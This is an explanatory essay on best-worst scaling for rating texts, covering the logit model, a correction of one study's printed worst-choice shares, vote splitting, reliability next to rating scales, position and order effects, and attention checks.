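On a rating scale, the rater gives each text a number, such as 1 to 5. In a paired comparison, the rater sees two texts and picks the better one. In a full ranking, the rater orders all the texts shown from best to worst, while in a best-worst choice the rater picks only the best and the worst.

Picking the best and worst of three texts ranks all three. If a rater picks A as best and C as worst, B must be in the middle, so A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Picking only the best would leave the order of B and C unknown. With four texts, the best and worst picks determine five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the two middle texts unknown. In a set of k texts, they determine 2k − 3 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This share falls quickly as sets grow, to seven of ten pairs for five texts and nine of fifteen for six.

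| Question | Texts to read | Decisions | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Rating scale, three texts | 3 | 3 | Up to 3 of 3, fewer if scores are equal |
| Best of three | 3 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Best and worst of three (same as a full ranking) | 3 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

Three paired comparisons would cover the same pairs as one triad, but the rater would have to read six texts instead of three. However, paired comparisons can reveal that a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas a triad forces those preferences into an order.

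Paired comparison becomes impractical for long lists, since 72 items make 2,556 pairs. *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling* (Louviere, Lings and colleagues, 2013) shows how to cover a list with small sets. The researchers asked 420 people in Sydney about six weekend destinations, using ten sets of three in which each destination appeared five times and was grouped with each other destination twice.

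Dai and colleagues had five types of explanation, which make ten pairs. Their two surveys covered six of these pairs, because Survey 2 compared the summaries only with the winner of Survey 1. The negative and mixed counterfactuals might also have beaten the summaries, but no rater compared them with the summaries directly. Five types also make ten triads, and a single survey using all ten would have included every pair in three triads.

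### The model behind the scores

Louviere invented the best-worst task in 1987 at the University of Alberta because he was curious what a "bottom" choice would add to a "top" one. *Best-Worst Scaling*, by Louviere, Flynn and Marley, reports that the doctoral student who first tried the task came back to ask what it was for, and that Louviere had no idea how it worked. In 1992 Finn and Louviere published a study that used the method to measure public concern about food safety. Their sample cared little about food safety, and this finding helped to avert an expensive advertising campaign to reassure the public. Marketing journals rejected several later papers on the method, and Marley and Louviere did not publish its formal theory until 2005.

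The theory assumes that each text has a fixed strength, u, and that on each occasion a rater perceives that strength plus a random error. The rater picks whichever text seems strongest at that moment. Any single choice can therefore be off target, but choices are right on average. If the errors follow a particular skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking text i as the best of three is

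P(i is best) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃)]

where exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Suppose exp(u) is 1.6 for a counterfactual and 1 for each of two summaries. The formula predicts that raters pick the counterfactual as best 1.6 ÷ 3.6 = 44 per cent of the time and each summary 28 per cent, which is very close to what happened in Survey 2.

For the worst choice, the model uses the same strengths with the sign reversed:

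P(i is worst) = exp(−uᵢ) / [exp(−u₁) + exp(−u₂) + exp(−u₃)]

The counterfactual's term is now 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625, so raters should pick it as worst 0.625 ÷ 2.625 = 24 per cent of the time, and each summary 38 per cent. This version lets a rater pick the same text as both best and worst. *A Best–Worst Measure of Attitudes toward Buying Seabream and Seabass Products* removes the best pick before modelling the worst, which would lower the counterfactual's figure to 21 per cent. *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* uses a third version, which treats the two answers as one choice of the pair that differs most. If the strengths are adjusted so that the counterfactual still gets 44 per cent of best picks, this version also gives it close to 24 per cent of worst picks.

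In practice, researchers rarely need the formula. They can subtract the number of times a text was picked as worst from the number of times it was picked as best. Marley and Louviere proved that, in a logit model of this kind, these differences contain all the information in the data about the strengths. When Louviere and colleagues tested this on their weekend destinations, the simple scores lined up almost exactly with the fitted models. The scores also matched how often people said they had visited each place in the past year, with an R-squared of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). This is encouraging, but it rests on six destinations and on people's memory of their own trips.

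### Scoring Survey 2

The best-minus-worst score is the share of trials in which raters picked a text as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst. It runs from −1 to 1. In a triad, it converts directly into an average rank. If B is the share of best picks and W the share of worst picks, the text ranks first in B of the trials, third in W and second in the rest:

average rank = 1 × B + 3 × W + 2 × (1 − B − W) = 2 − B + W

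The formula works only if each rater picks different texts as best and worst. This holds here because Dai and colleagues dropped answers in which a rater picked the same text for both.

The results table for Survey 2 gives the overall share of responses that chose each explanation as worst: 0.25 for the counterfactual, 0.40 for the extractive summary and 0.35 for the abstractive summary. The first two figures cannot be right. The same table splits the responses into four subgroups, by whether raters had heard the claim before and whether they thought it was real, and an overall share has to lie between the lowest and highest subgroup shares. The counterfactual's subgroup shares are 0.29, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.27, all above its overall share of 0.25. The extractive summary's highest subgroup share is 0.38, below its overall share of 0.40.

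Weighting each subgroup by its number of responses (416, 64, 136 and 349) gives worst shares of about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. Two other results in the paper support these figures. Dai and colleagues report a chi-square of 6.46 for the worst choices. The recalculated shares give about 6.1, which is as close as rounded subgroup figures allow, while the printed ones would give about 34. They also print average ranks of 1.86, 2.05 and 2.08. The recalculated shares reproduce all three, while the printed shares would give 1.81, 2.13 and 2.07. The preprint and the final version contain the same mistake, so anyone quoting the worst shares should use the recalculated ones:

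| Explanation | Best | Middle | Worst | Best minus worst | Average rank | Pairings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative counterfactual | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.86 | 57% |
| Extractive summary | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.05 | 2.05 | 47% |
| Abstractive summary | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.08 | 2.08 | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the average rank. The counterfactual's average rank of 1.86 means that it ranked below 0.86 of its two rivals on average, so it lost 43 per cent of its pairings and won 57 per cent. This is how often a rater would be expected to prefer it to one of the two summaries, chosen at random. The published shares don't show whether it did better against one summary than the other.

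After the correction, the counterfactual still ranks first, but its lead is smaller because the printed shares imply a score of 0.19 instead of 0.14. The extractive summary is no longer the worst of the three, although the two summaries are so close that their order means little.

In Survey 1, the affirmative counterfactual's share of the "worst" choices was 0.31, against 0.34 for each of the other two forms, and the difference was not significant. Its score of 0.09 means that it won about 55 per cent of its pairings with the other counterfactuals, a very small advantage for the form that Dai and colleagues carried forward.

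Worst picks can also change the conclusion for a subgroup. In Survey 2, 136 responses came from raters who hadn't heard the claim and believed it. The counterfactual took 0.41 of their best picks, against 0.30 and 0.29 for the summaries, but it also took 0.40 of their worst picks. Its score was therefore 0.01 and its average rank 1.99, almost exactly the middle, which we couldn't have seen from best picks alone. An explanation ought to matter most for these raters, since they had just accepted a false claim, though with so few responses the result could be chance.

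Across the whole survey, the counterfactual's worst share of 30 per cent is well above the 21 to 24 per cent that the model predicts from its best share. Raters were more divided about it than the model's single scale of strength allows. Perhaps some people dislike its "if we were to say" wording, however well it identifies the error. Raters may also have used different standards to pick the best and the worst. When Dai and colleagues asked for the main reason behind each pick, raters most often named accuracy for the best explanation and incompleteness for the worst, as in one rater's comment that "It does not address the issue".

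Some specialists in choice modelling expect this kind of asymmetry because looking for the best and looking for the worst are different tasks. One can also be easier than the other. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), pairs of people picked the best and worst from sets of four historical texts. Two pairs of annotators had Cohen's kappa scores (where 0 is chance agreement) of 0.56 and 0.51 for the best pick and 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst. The researchers attributed the difference to their data. A study of explanations should therefore report best and worst shares separately before combining them, since a single score could hide disagreement among readers about a text.

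### When similar texts split the vote

The share of raters who pick a text as best can mislead when two of the three texts are alike. Suppose 50 of 100 raters prefer any summary to a counterfactual, and the other 50 prefer the reverse. If they see one summary and one counterfactual, each text gets 50 per cent of the picks. If a second, nearly identical summary is added, the 50 raters who prefer summaries divide evenly between the two. Each summary then gets 25 per cent and the counterfactual leads with 50 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

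Counting the worst picks corrects this. The 50 people who like summaries all pick the counterfactual as worst, and the other 50 split their worst picks evenly between the two summaries. The counterfactual scores 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and each summary scores 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so all three tie, as they should.

With slightly different numbers, the text most often picked as best can even be the one that most raters like least. If 40 raters prefer the counterfactual and 60 prefer summaries, the counterfactual gets 40 per cent of the best picks and each of the two summaries gets 30 per cent, although 60 per cent of raters put the counterfactual last. The counterfactual scores −0.2 and each summary scores 0.1.

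The choice formula does not account for similarity between texts. The ratio between two texts' chances of being picked depends only on their own strengths, so adding a third text should reduce both chances by the same proportion. If a counterfactual and a summary are equally strong, adding a copy of the summary should leave each of the three with a third of the picks. Raters who care mainly about the kind of text would instead give the counterfactual 50% of the picks and each summary 25%. A model fitted to those picks would estimate the counterfactual to be twice as strong as either summary.

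Vote-splitting could have affected Survey 2, because it set one counterfactual against two summaries and more than half the best picks went to a summary. The worst picks suggest that this was not the main reason for the counterfactual's lead. If raters had seen the summaries as interchangeable, everyone who picked one as best would have named the counterfactual as worst, and its worst share would have been about 0.56, but it was 0.30. Among the raters who preferred a summary, about 54 per cent put the counterfactual last and 46 per cent put the other summary last, which is close to chance. It is plausible that raters saw the summaries as different, since in the paper's examples the two summaries of the same evidence often covered different facts.

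The best picks alone still overstate the counterfactual's lead. Under the formula, they imply that it would beat a summary in 1.6 ÷ 2.6 = 62 per cent of pairings. Counting the worst picks as well lowers the estimate to 57 per cent.

Even when raters also pick the worst text, a text's score still depends partly on the others shown with it. If two explanations are equally good and the third is obviously useless, raters will split the best picks evenly between the good ones and name the useless one as worst every time. The good ones each score 0.5, but would score 0 if compared only with each other. A researcher could therefore inflate a score by choosing a weak rival, so it matters that Dai and colleagues had to rebuild both of the systems that produced the summaries.

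### Are the answers more reliable than ratings?

Many researchers choose best-worst questions because they expect more consistent answers than rating scales give. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list the usual complaints about rating scales. Two people with the same opinion may give different numbers, and one person's numbers may change from day to day. Many people also favour one part of the scale, and the steps can be too coarse or too fine.

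They then compared the two methods by having crowdworkers judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the first method, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For the second, they built 6,414 sets of four terms, with each term in eight sets, and ten workers picked the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Each method used about 64,000 annotations, counting one worker's score for a term or one worker's picks for a set as a single annotation.

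The researchers couldn't know a word's true positivity, so they measured whether repeating the exercise would give the same result. They divided the answers at random into two halves, ranked the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. Averaged over 100 random splits, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap grew when there were fewer answers or harder terms. For 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings. When workers saw 180 of the terms a second time, they changed their rating in 37 per cent of cases.

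Best-worst choices reached a correlation of 0.95 with three annotations per term, 30 per cent of the ten that ratings needed. But annotators read 12 terms and click six times to judge three sets of four, compared with ten terms and ten clicks for ratings, so best-worst choices saved clicks but not reading. This hardly matters for single words, but most of the saving would disappear with explanations, because raters have to read them and compare them with a claim.

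Their method also relied on showing each term in many different sets. An earlier paper of theirs, *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (2016), reported that only about 80 per cent of answers matched the majority answer to the same question, yet rankings from the two halves of the data correlated at 0.98 because individual disagreements averaged out. Two or three answers per question gave almost the same ranking as ten, since each term still appeared in eight questions.

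An explanation of a false claim cannot move between sets in this way, because it makes sense only beside its own claim. Survey 2 had 965 usable responses for up to 500 claims, or roughly two per claim, which is far too few to determine which explanation of a particular claim was best. The survey can rank only types of explanation, by pooling responses across many claims, so its reliability depends on whether repeating it would produce the same ranking.

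Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of reliability in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, on a task much closer to judging explanations. Mechanical Turk workers read news articles and judged whether machine-written summaries were factually consistent with the articles. The study used 100 articles from each of two collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and four summaries of each article, each written by a different system. Three workers judged each summary, either by rating it on a five-point scale or by picking the most and least consistent of the four.

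| Measure | Collection | Five-point scale | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on individual summaries (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | CNN/DailyMail | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Agreement on individual summaries | XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between halves for the four systems | CNN/DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between halves for the four systems | XSum | 0.93 | 0.90 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst choices were much more reliable than ratings on a scale. Most of the summaries were good, and workers rated many of them 4 or 5. Tang and colleagues suspect that having to choose made workers look for differences they could ignore when using the scale. On XSum, where the systems differed more, the scale did slightly better at ranking them. These correlations cover only four systems, so small gaps are weak evidence, but the large gap on CNN/DailyMail is hard to dismiss. Agreement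 on individual summaries was low with every method.

The advantage of best-worst choices over a rating scale depends on how close the explanations are in quality, which researchers could check with a small pilot study that uses ratings. If nearly every explanation gets a 4 or a 5, they will probably learn more from best-worst choices. If the scores are spread out, a scale will rank the explanations about as well and also show whether any of them is good.

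Other work has questioned whether the method is worth the extra time. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best-worst choices take about 4.5 times as long as simple labelling. They ranked several thousand product reviews by how positive they were, using repeated rounds of best-worst choices, and then tested whether simpler methods gave the same order. Slider ratings came closest, and their average over ten raters correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. They conclude that researchers can comfortably rely on direct ratings.

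That conclusion holds for product reviews, which range from furious to delighted, but it may not hold for subtler judgments. When workers in the same paper used the slider to judge replies in a conversation, the correlation between workers was only about 0.3. The quality of an explanation is probably more like the quality of a reply than the mood of a review. Han and colleagues also used the best-worst ranking as their standard, so their results show that a slider can imitate that ranking but cannot show that a slider is better.

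A language model can also act as the rater. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of emotion in tweets. Its best-worst choices correlated with human scores at 0.78 and its paired comparisons at 0.77, while the best version of a rating scale reached 0.66. But the human scores came from best-worst choices on the same sets of four tweets, which favored that method. The near-tie with paired comparison suggests that comparing texts matters more than how the comparison is set up.

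More recent comparisons support that broader point. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who compared captioned images in pairs worked faster and agreed with one another more than people who rated them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both ways. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for paired comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. When rating, one expert gave the top or bottom score 10 per cent of the time and another 81 per cent. Researchers still rely on the 2017 result when choosing a method. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, annotators made 718 best-worst comparisons to score how intense the praise in a sentence was.

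All of this is evidence that people's answers are consistent, not that they are right. Raters could agree perfectly because they all prefer the longer text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) addresses that risk with 300 extra comparisons in which the researchers rewrote the weaker text to reverse which of the two was longer. Dai and colleagues kept every explanation to one sentence, but the affirmative counterfactual has an extra clause, so it is longer than a summary that gives the same fact. Their results cannot separate a preference for the counterfactual form from a preference for length.

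### Should raters be able to say "equal"?

The main argument for a forced choice is that raters on CNN/DailyMail often gave equal scores when they could. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* could declare a tie, and their tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group, which the researchers take as a sign that too many ties hide real differences. The experts evidently interpreted the tie button differently. Those who used it most may also have been less attentive or had unusual taste, in which case removing the button would not have brought them closer to the group.

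Forcing a choice does little harm if undecided raters choose at random, because their picks cancel out. It does more harm if they fall back on a habit, such as taking whichever text comes first. In either case, the researcher can't tell indifference from disagreement. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters see no difference between two explanations, 30 prefer the first and 10 prefer the second. With a tie button, the researcher sees all three groups. Without one, the undecided raters split evenly and the result is 60 to 40, the same as if 60 raters firmly preferred the first explanation and 40 firmly preferred the second. A researcher who saw only that result could conclude that the choice of explanation matters to most readers, when the result with ties suggests that it hardly does.

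Raters can also express how strongly they feel without a tie button. Tang and colleagues asked raters to pick the best and worst summaries, then rate the gap between them on a three-point scale. When they used these ratings as weights, agreement on individual CNN/DailyMail summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.29, the highest of any method they tried on that dataset. *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* compared best-worst choices with a "trio-wise" task, in which people see three items and choose a location that reflects how strongly they prefer each.

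None of these methods shows whether the winning explanation is any good. As Louviere, Flynn and Marley point out, people may find even the best option in a set unacceptable, or even the worst acceptable. Researchers could address this by following the two picks with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the best explanation is good enough to appear beside the claim, which would add one click and no reading.

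## The order in which explanations are shown

A rater who cannot decide between three explanations, and has no button for saying so, may simply take the one at the top. If the same explanation always sits there, its score rises for a reason that has nothing to do with its quality. Survey researchers call any change in answers that comes from position or sequence an order effect. A survey like the one Dai and colleagues ran contains four orders that could each sway the answers:

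- the position of the explanations on the screen
- whether the rater picks the best explanation or the worst one first
- the sequence of the claims
- whether the rater judges the claim before seeing the explanations

Controlling one of these does nothing about the others.

### Primacy, recency and contrast

Primacy is the advantage an item gets from being near the start of a list. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, measured it with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Two-thirds of the sample saw the standard order and the rest saw the reverse. Honesty was chosen by 66 per cent of people when it was third on the card and 48 per cent when it was third from the end. Good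 manners fell from 26 per cent at the top of the card to 10 per cent at the bottom, and went from the fifth most chosen quality to the eleventh.

Krosnick and Alwin give two reasons why readers favour early items. People think harder about the first few and then judge the rest against them. Many also stop at the first answer that seems good enough, a habit called satisficing. The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, who presumably need more effort to compare items carefully. The group that saw the standard order was better educated than the other group, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

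Recency, an advantage for items at the end, is expected when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, and only the last is followed by a pause. A rater who heard three explanations over the telephone would probably lean towards the third.

The item shown just before another can affect how people rate it. The blog Healthcare Economist describes a survey by Pinto-Prades and colleagues in which nearly 1,500 people valued different states of health. They valued a middling state lower when it came just after the best one, and higher when it came just after the worst one, than when they judged it first. An adequate explanation could likewise be rated higher after a muddled one.

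### What shuffling repairs

Suppose 1,000 raters compare explanations A and B, which are equally good, and 10 per cent of them always click whichever comes first. The other 900 split evenly. If A always comes first, it gets all 100 habitual clicks and wins by 550 to 450. A chi-square test gives 10, far above the threshold of 3.84 for two options, so the researcher would report a clear preference that the raters do not have. Recruiting more people makes this worse, since 10,000 raters with the same habit would give a statistic of 100.

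If the software randomizes the order for each rater, about 50 of the habitual clicks go to A and 50 to B. Neither explanation has an advantage any more, but A's total still varies by chance, usually between 470 and 530 votes.

Shuffling leaves the habitual clicks in the data. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 900 attentive raters prefer A. A then gets 540 of their votes and about 50 of the habitual ones, or 59 per cent in all. Its lead shrinks from 20 points to 18, and the researcher needs about 23 per cent more raters to detect it equally well. Krosnick and Alwin likewise argue that randomising turns the order effect into unreliability but leaves each person's answer distorted. *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984) also argues that rotating the options does not eliminate position bias.

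If three equally good explanations were shown in a fixed order and 10 per cent of raters always picked the top one, the picks would split 40, 30 and 30. In Survey 1, the best picks split 40, 32 and 28. If the affirmative counterfactual had always been at the top, this habit could have accounted for nearly the whole result.

### Drawing orders by chance or by design

Randomisation draws each order by chance. Counterbalancing makes every order occur equally often by design. Johnson and Miles, in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, fully counterbalanced the candidates' places on the ballot in an experimental election. Three explanations have six possible orders:

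| Order | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Orders 1 to 3 form a Latin square, in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. Using only these three orders gives each explanation an equal share of the top, middle and bottom places, but it does not balance which explanation follows which. B comes directly after A in two of the three orders, and C never does. If A is muddled and makes whatever comes next look better, only B benefits. Using all six orders solves this because each explanation then directly follows each of the others twice.

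For triads there is little reason to use only the three orders in a Latin square, since software can handle all six possible orders as easily. The square is more useful for longer lists, since five explanations have 120 possible orders and a square needs only five of them.

The choice between randomising and counterbalancing matters most in small studies. Sun and colleagues drew the orders at random for their 120 sets of rankings. Each of their three methods would have come first 40 times on average, but could easily have come first anywhere from 30 to 50 times. Counterbalancing would have put each method first exactly 40 times. With thousands of trials, random orders are balanced well enough. Even counterbalanced orders can become uneven when a researcher discards some raters' answers, because those raters may not be spread evenly across the orders.

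### The orders in the counterfactual study

Dai and colleagues write that they showed the three explanations in a randomised order "among participants". They may have drawn one order per rater and kept it for all five claims, or drawn a new order for each claim. Under either method, raters who habitually click the top explanation would not systematically favour any one type. But if each rater kept one order, a habitual clicker gave all four usable votes to the same type, which doubles the random noise from such raters compared with drawing a new order for each claim. With a fixed order, a rater might also notice by the third claim that the top text always begins "If we were to say", and stop reading it.

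Sun and colleagues avoided this by drawing a new order for every claim, so a participant might see the explanations as A, B, C for one claim and C, A, B for the next. They also gave the texts neutral labels ("Explanation A", B and C) so that nobody could guess how a text had been made or which one the researchers favoured. However, the instructions tell participants that the three lettered explanations will change places during the study, which suggests that each letter stayed with the same method, and the sample screen is consistent with this. If so, a participant who liked Explanation B on the first few claims could look for B on the rest. Assigning the letters after the shuffle, so that A is always the top text, would prevent this.

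Raters can also recognise a type of explanation by its distinctive style, even when its label is neutral. In the counterfactual study, any rater could have recognised the "If we were to say" wording after one or two claims.

Keeping the three explanations in the same order for both picks saves raters from having to find a text again, and probably prevents some wrong clicks. It also exposes raters who always click in the same place, because they pick the same explanation as both best and worst. Dai and colleagues dropped those answers. If the order had been reshuffled between the two screens, two-thirds of them would have looked like real preferences. The check does not catch raters who always pick the top text as best and the bottom one as worst.

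Asking half the raters for the worst explanation first matters because raters make their second pick under different conditions from their first. In the General Social Survey experiment, the order of the qualities on the card strongly affected which ones people called most desirable, but only one of the 13 changed significantly when people picked the least important. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then people knew the list and had three fewer items to consider. Interviewers always asked about the most desirable qualities first, so we can't tell from the data whether order effects are weaker for "least" questions or for second questions.

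*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* uses a national survey about hair care to separate the effect of choice order from the effect of choosing best or worst, and finds both. Later choices followed people's preferences more closely than earlier ones, and people were more certain about what they liked least than about what they liked most. In *Two for the price of one* (2022), which randomly assigned people to best-worst, best-best or ranking questions, first choices also differed from second choices.

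Splitting the raters in half means that neither pick always benefits from being second. This averages the effect of order but doesn't remove it. Readers can see how large the effect was only if the researchers report the two halves separately, which Dai and colleagues do not do.

Every rater scored the claim's accuracy before seeing the explanations, so the study has no comparison group to show how that question affected later answers. The question could have favoured one type of explanation, though not whichever was shown at the top. For example, it could have made raters look more closely at the claim's wording, which the counterfactual explanation quotes and the summaries don't. It may also have made them think about accuracy, the reason they most often gave for their choice of best explanation.

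Research on satisfaction surveys suggests that the direction of order effects is hard to predict. In *Question order bias revisited*, people rated a public service higher overall after rating its separate aspects, which contradicted an earlier study. The proposed reason is that the earlier study asked about several distinct services, which may have served as a contrast, while ratings of one service's own aspects blended into the overall rating. A researcher who needs to know what raters believed beforehand could ask a random half of them, then compare the two halves to see whether asking affected their picks.

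The sequence of claims is the least worrying of the four orders, because every trial contains all three types of explanation and a rater's tiredness affects them all. Discarding the first claim as practice, as Dai and colleagues did, removes the answers people gave while still working out the task, but it also loses a fifth of the paid judgments. Sun and colleagues instead showed a worked example before the study, which lost no data. Neither method deals with changes that build up later. By the fifth claim, a rater has read the same counterfactual formula five times and may have come to find it clear or tiresome.

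The paper does not explain how the survey ordered the claims. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, randomised the order of 200 side-by-side comparisons separately for each group of annotators and allowed breaks, so that tiredness would not always affect the same items.

### How large position effects are

*Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys* (Campbell and Erdem, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence on best-worst questions. In Britain in 2010, 616 people answered questions about whom they trusted to inform them about nanotechnology in food. Each person saw eight screens, with five of 16 institutions on each, and picked the most and least trustworthy of the five. Across the survey's 300 versions, every institution appeared in each of the five places about equally often, so without a position effect each place should have received 20 per cent of the picks.

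| Place on the screen | Picked as most trusted | Picked as least trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 (bottom) | 18.0% | 21.1% |

Across 4,928 screens, both patterns are unlikely to be due to chance (chi-squares of 52.0 and 15.5, against a threshold of 9.49). The effect on the "most trusted" picks is clearly larger.

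Campbell and Erdem then fitted a model that groups people by how they seem to choose. They conclude that about half the respondents used position to some extent, and the estimates imply that 22 per cent used nothing else. Position probably mattered less than that suggests. Of all respondents, 6 per cent belong to a group that would pick the top institution as most trusted 40 per cent of the time and the bottom one 4 per cent. Another 16 per cent belong to a group that would pick the top one 24 per cent of the time and the bottom one 16 per cent. This is close to choosing at random, so many of them may have been guessing, with no strong preference for any position. In the raw counts, the top institution's share would rise from 20 to 23 per cent if only about 4 per cent of people always clicked it.

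The same two researchers later used sets of three in *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions*. Over 15,129 choices, people picked the top item as best 34 per cent of the time and as worst 31 per cent. They picked the bottom item as best 31 per cent of the time and as worst 35 per cent. An item always at the top would therefore score about 0.07 higher on best-minus-worst than an equally good item always at the bottom. In Survey 1 the affirmative counterfactual scored 0.09 and the mixed one −0.06. A fixed order with the affirmative form at the top and the mixed form at the bottom could have produced nearly half of that 0.15 gap.

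Explanations take longer to read than the short items in these surveys, so raters have more reason to stop reading early. Order might therefore have a larger effect on a set of three explanations, although neither survey tested this.

Position can matter far more when a language model does the rating. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compares models' choices between two texts in both orders. In the median case, 40 per cent of the choices depended on the order, with a range of 8 to 84 per cent. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, preferred the machine-written version of its own product descriptions 83 per cent of the time on items where it gave the same answer in both orders, but only 63 per cent of the time across all items. Order-dependent choices diluted the measured preference, as in the example of the habitual clickers, but on a much larger scale.

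The favoured position also differs between models. When models picked from five options in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first and Gemma-3-27B the fifth. Ten judgments in balanced orders agreed with human ratings detectably better than ten in one fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never detectably worse. The gains came from the models with the strongest bias. In *Fragile preferences*, several models favoured the first of two options when both were good and the second when both were poor. A researcher who uses a model as a rater can show it every triad in all six orders, which would be tedious for a person.

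### Testing for a position effect afterwards

A researcher can check finished data for a position effect if the survey varied the order of the explanations and recorded it for every trial. If the order never changed, the same explanation was always on top, so no analysis can separate the effect of its position from the effect of the explanation itself.

The simplest check for a position effect is to count how many best picks went to each place. If three explanations are shuffled and position has no effect, each place should get about a third of the best picks, and a chi-square above 5.99 suggests a position effect. The worst picks should be counted separately, since position can affect them in the opposite way. The researcher can then compare how often raters picked each explanation when it came first, second and third. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a test of this kind found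 a difference in 18 of 27 runs.

A more thorough method adds position to the choice formula. Each text's strength u gets a bonus g for the place it occupied on that screen:

P(i is best) = exp(uᵢ + gᵢ) / [exp(u₁ + g₁) + exp(u₂ + g₂) + exp(u₃ + g₃)]

If three texts are equally strong, a bonus of 0.29 for the top place gives the 40, 30 and 30 split from the earlier example. Fitting the formula to real data separates this bonus from u, which then estimates how good raters found the text apart from its place. *DIAL* (2026) describes the equivalent for paired comparisons, with display order as an additional variable in the model.

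Campbell and Erdem used this approach and found that position mattered much less than content. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, was −14,763 for a model in which every choice is random. Adding the institutions raised it by 2,267. Then adding position raised it by another 40, which is far more than chance would produce.

An ordinary survey may be too small to detect an effect of this size. Survey 2 had 965 responses. If they had split by position as the best picks did in the later study with sets of three, the chi-square would be about 2.5, well below the 5.99 needed for significance. A non-significant result in a survey of that size is weak evidence that position made no difference. Dai and colleagues don't report counts by position, so readers can't run this check from the paper alone.

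## Attention checks and careless answers

Shuffling the explanations stops raters who always click the top one from favouring any type, but it leaves their clicks in the data. Researchers can also try to identify these raters. A careless response is an answer given without regard to the content of the question. Psychologists also call this "insufficient effort responding" (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, 2025). *Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct measures, which add attention checks, from indirect measures, which look for signs of carelessness in the ordinary answers.

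Dai and colleagues used one direct attention check, which about 8 per cent of their raters failed. Raters could also pick the same explanation as both best and worst, which provides an indirect check. Enough of them did so to suggest that far more than 8 per cent of the answers were careless.

### What a pass shows

An instructed-response item tells people which option to click. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) gives an example from a 2018 survey: "Please mark strongly agree for this question." Someone who passes either read that one line or guessed correctly, and a random click on a five-point scale passes one time in five. These items suit long grids of ratings, where a careless person clicks down a column. Kung et al. (2018) write that the items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents in such surveys.

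Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a longer kind of attention check. The question looks like the others around it, but the instructions above it tell the reader to ignore it and do something else. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, describe one that begins with several sentences about decision-making, asks the reader to select both red and green, and ends with "What is your favorite color?" Depending on the question, only about 60 to 70 per cent of people passed. Passing shows that someone read a paragraph to its end. That is closer to what a study of explanations needs, but it does not show that they compared three sentences with a claim.

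Oppenheimer and colleagues advise making the check look like the rest of the survey, because a check that looks different measures a different kind of reading. The check can be short. In one version, a rating scale appears with no question, only an instruction to click a small blue circle instead. About 7 per cent of more than 1,000 students clicked the scale anyway.

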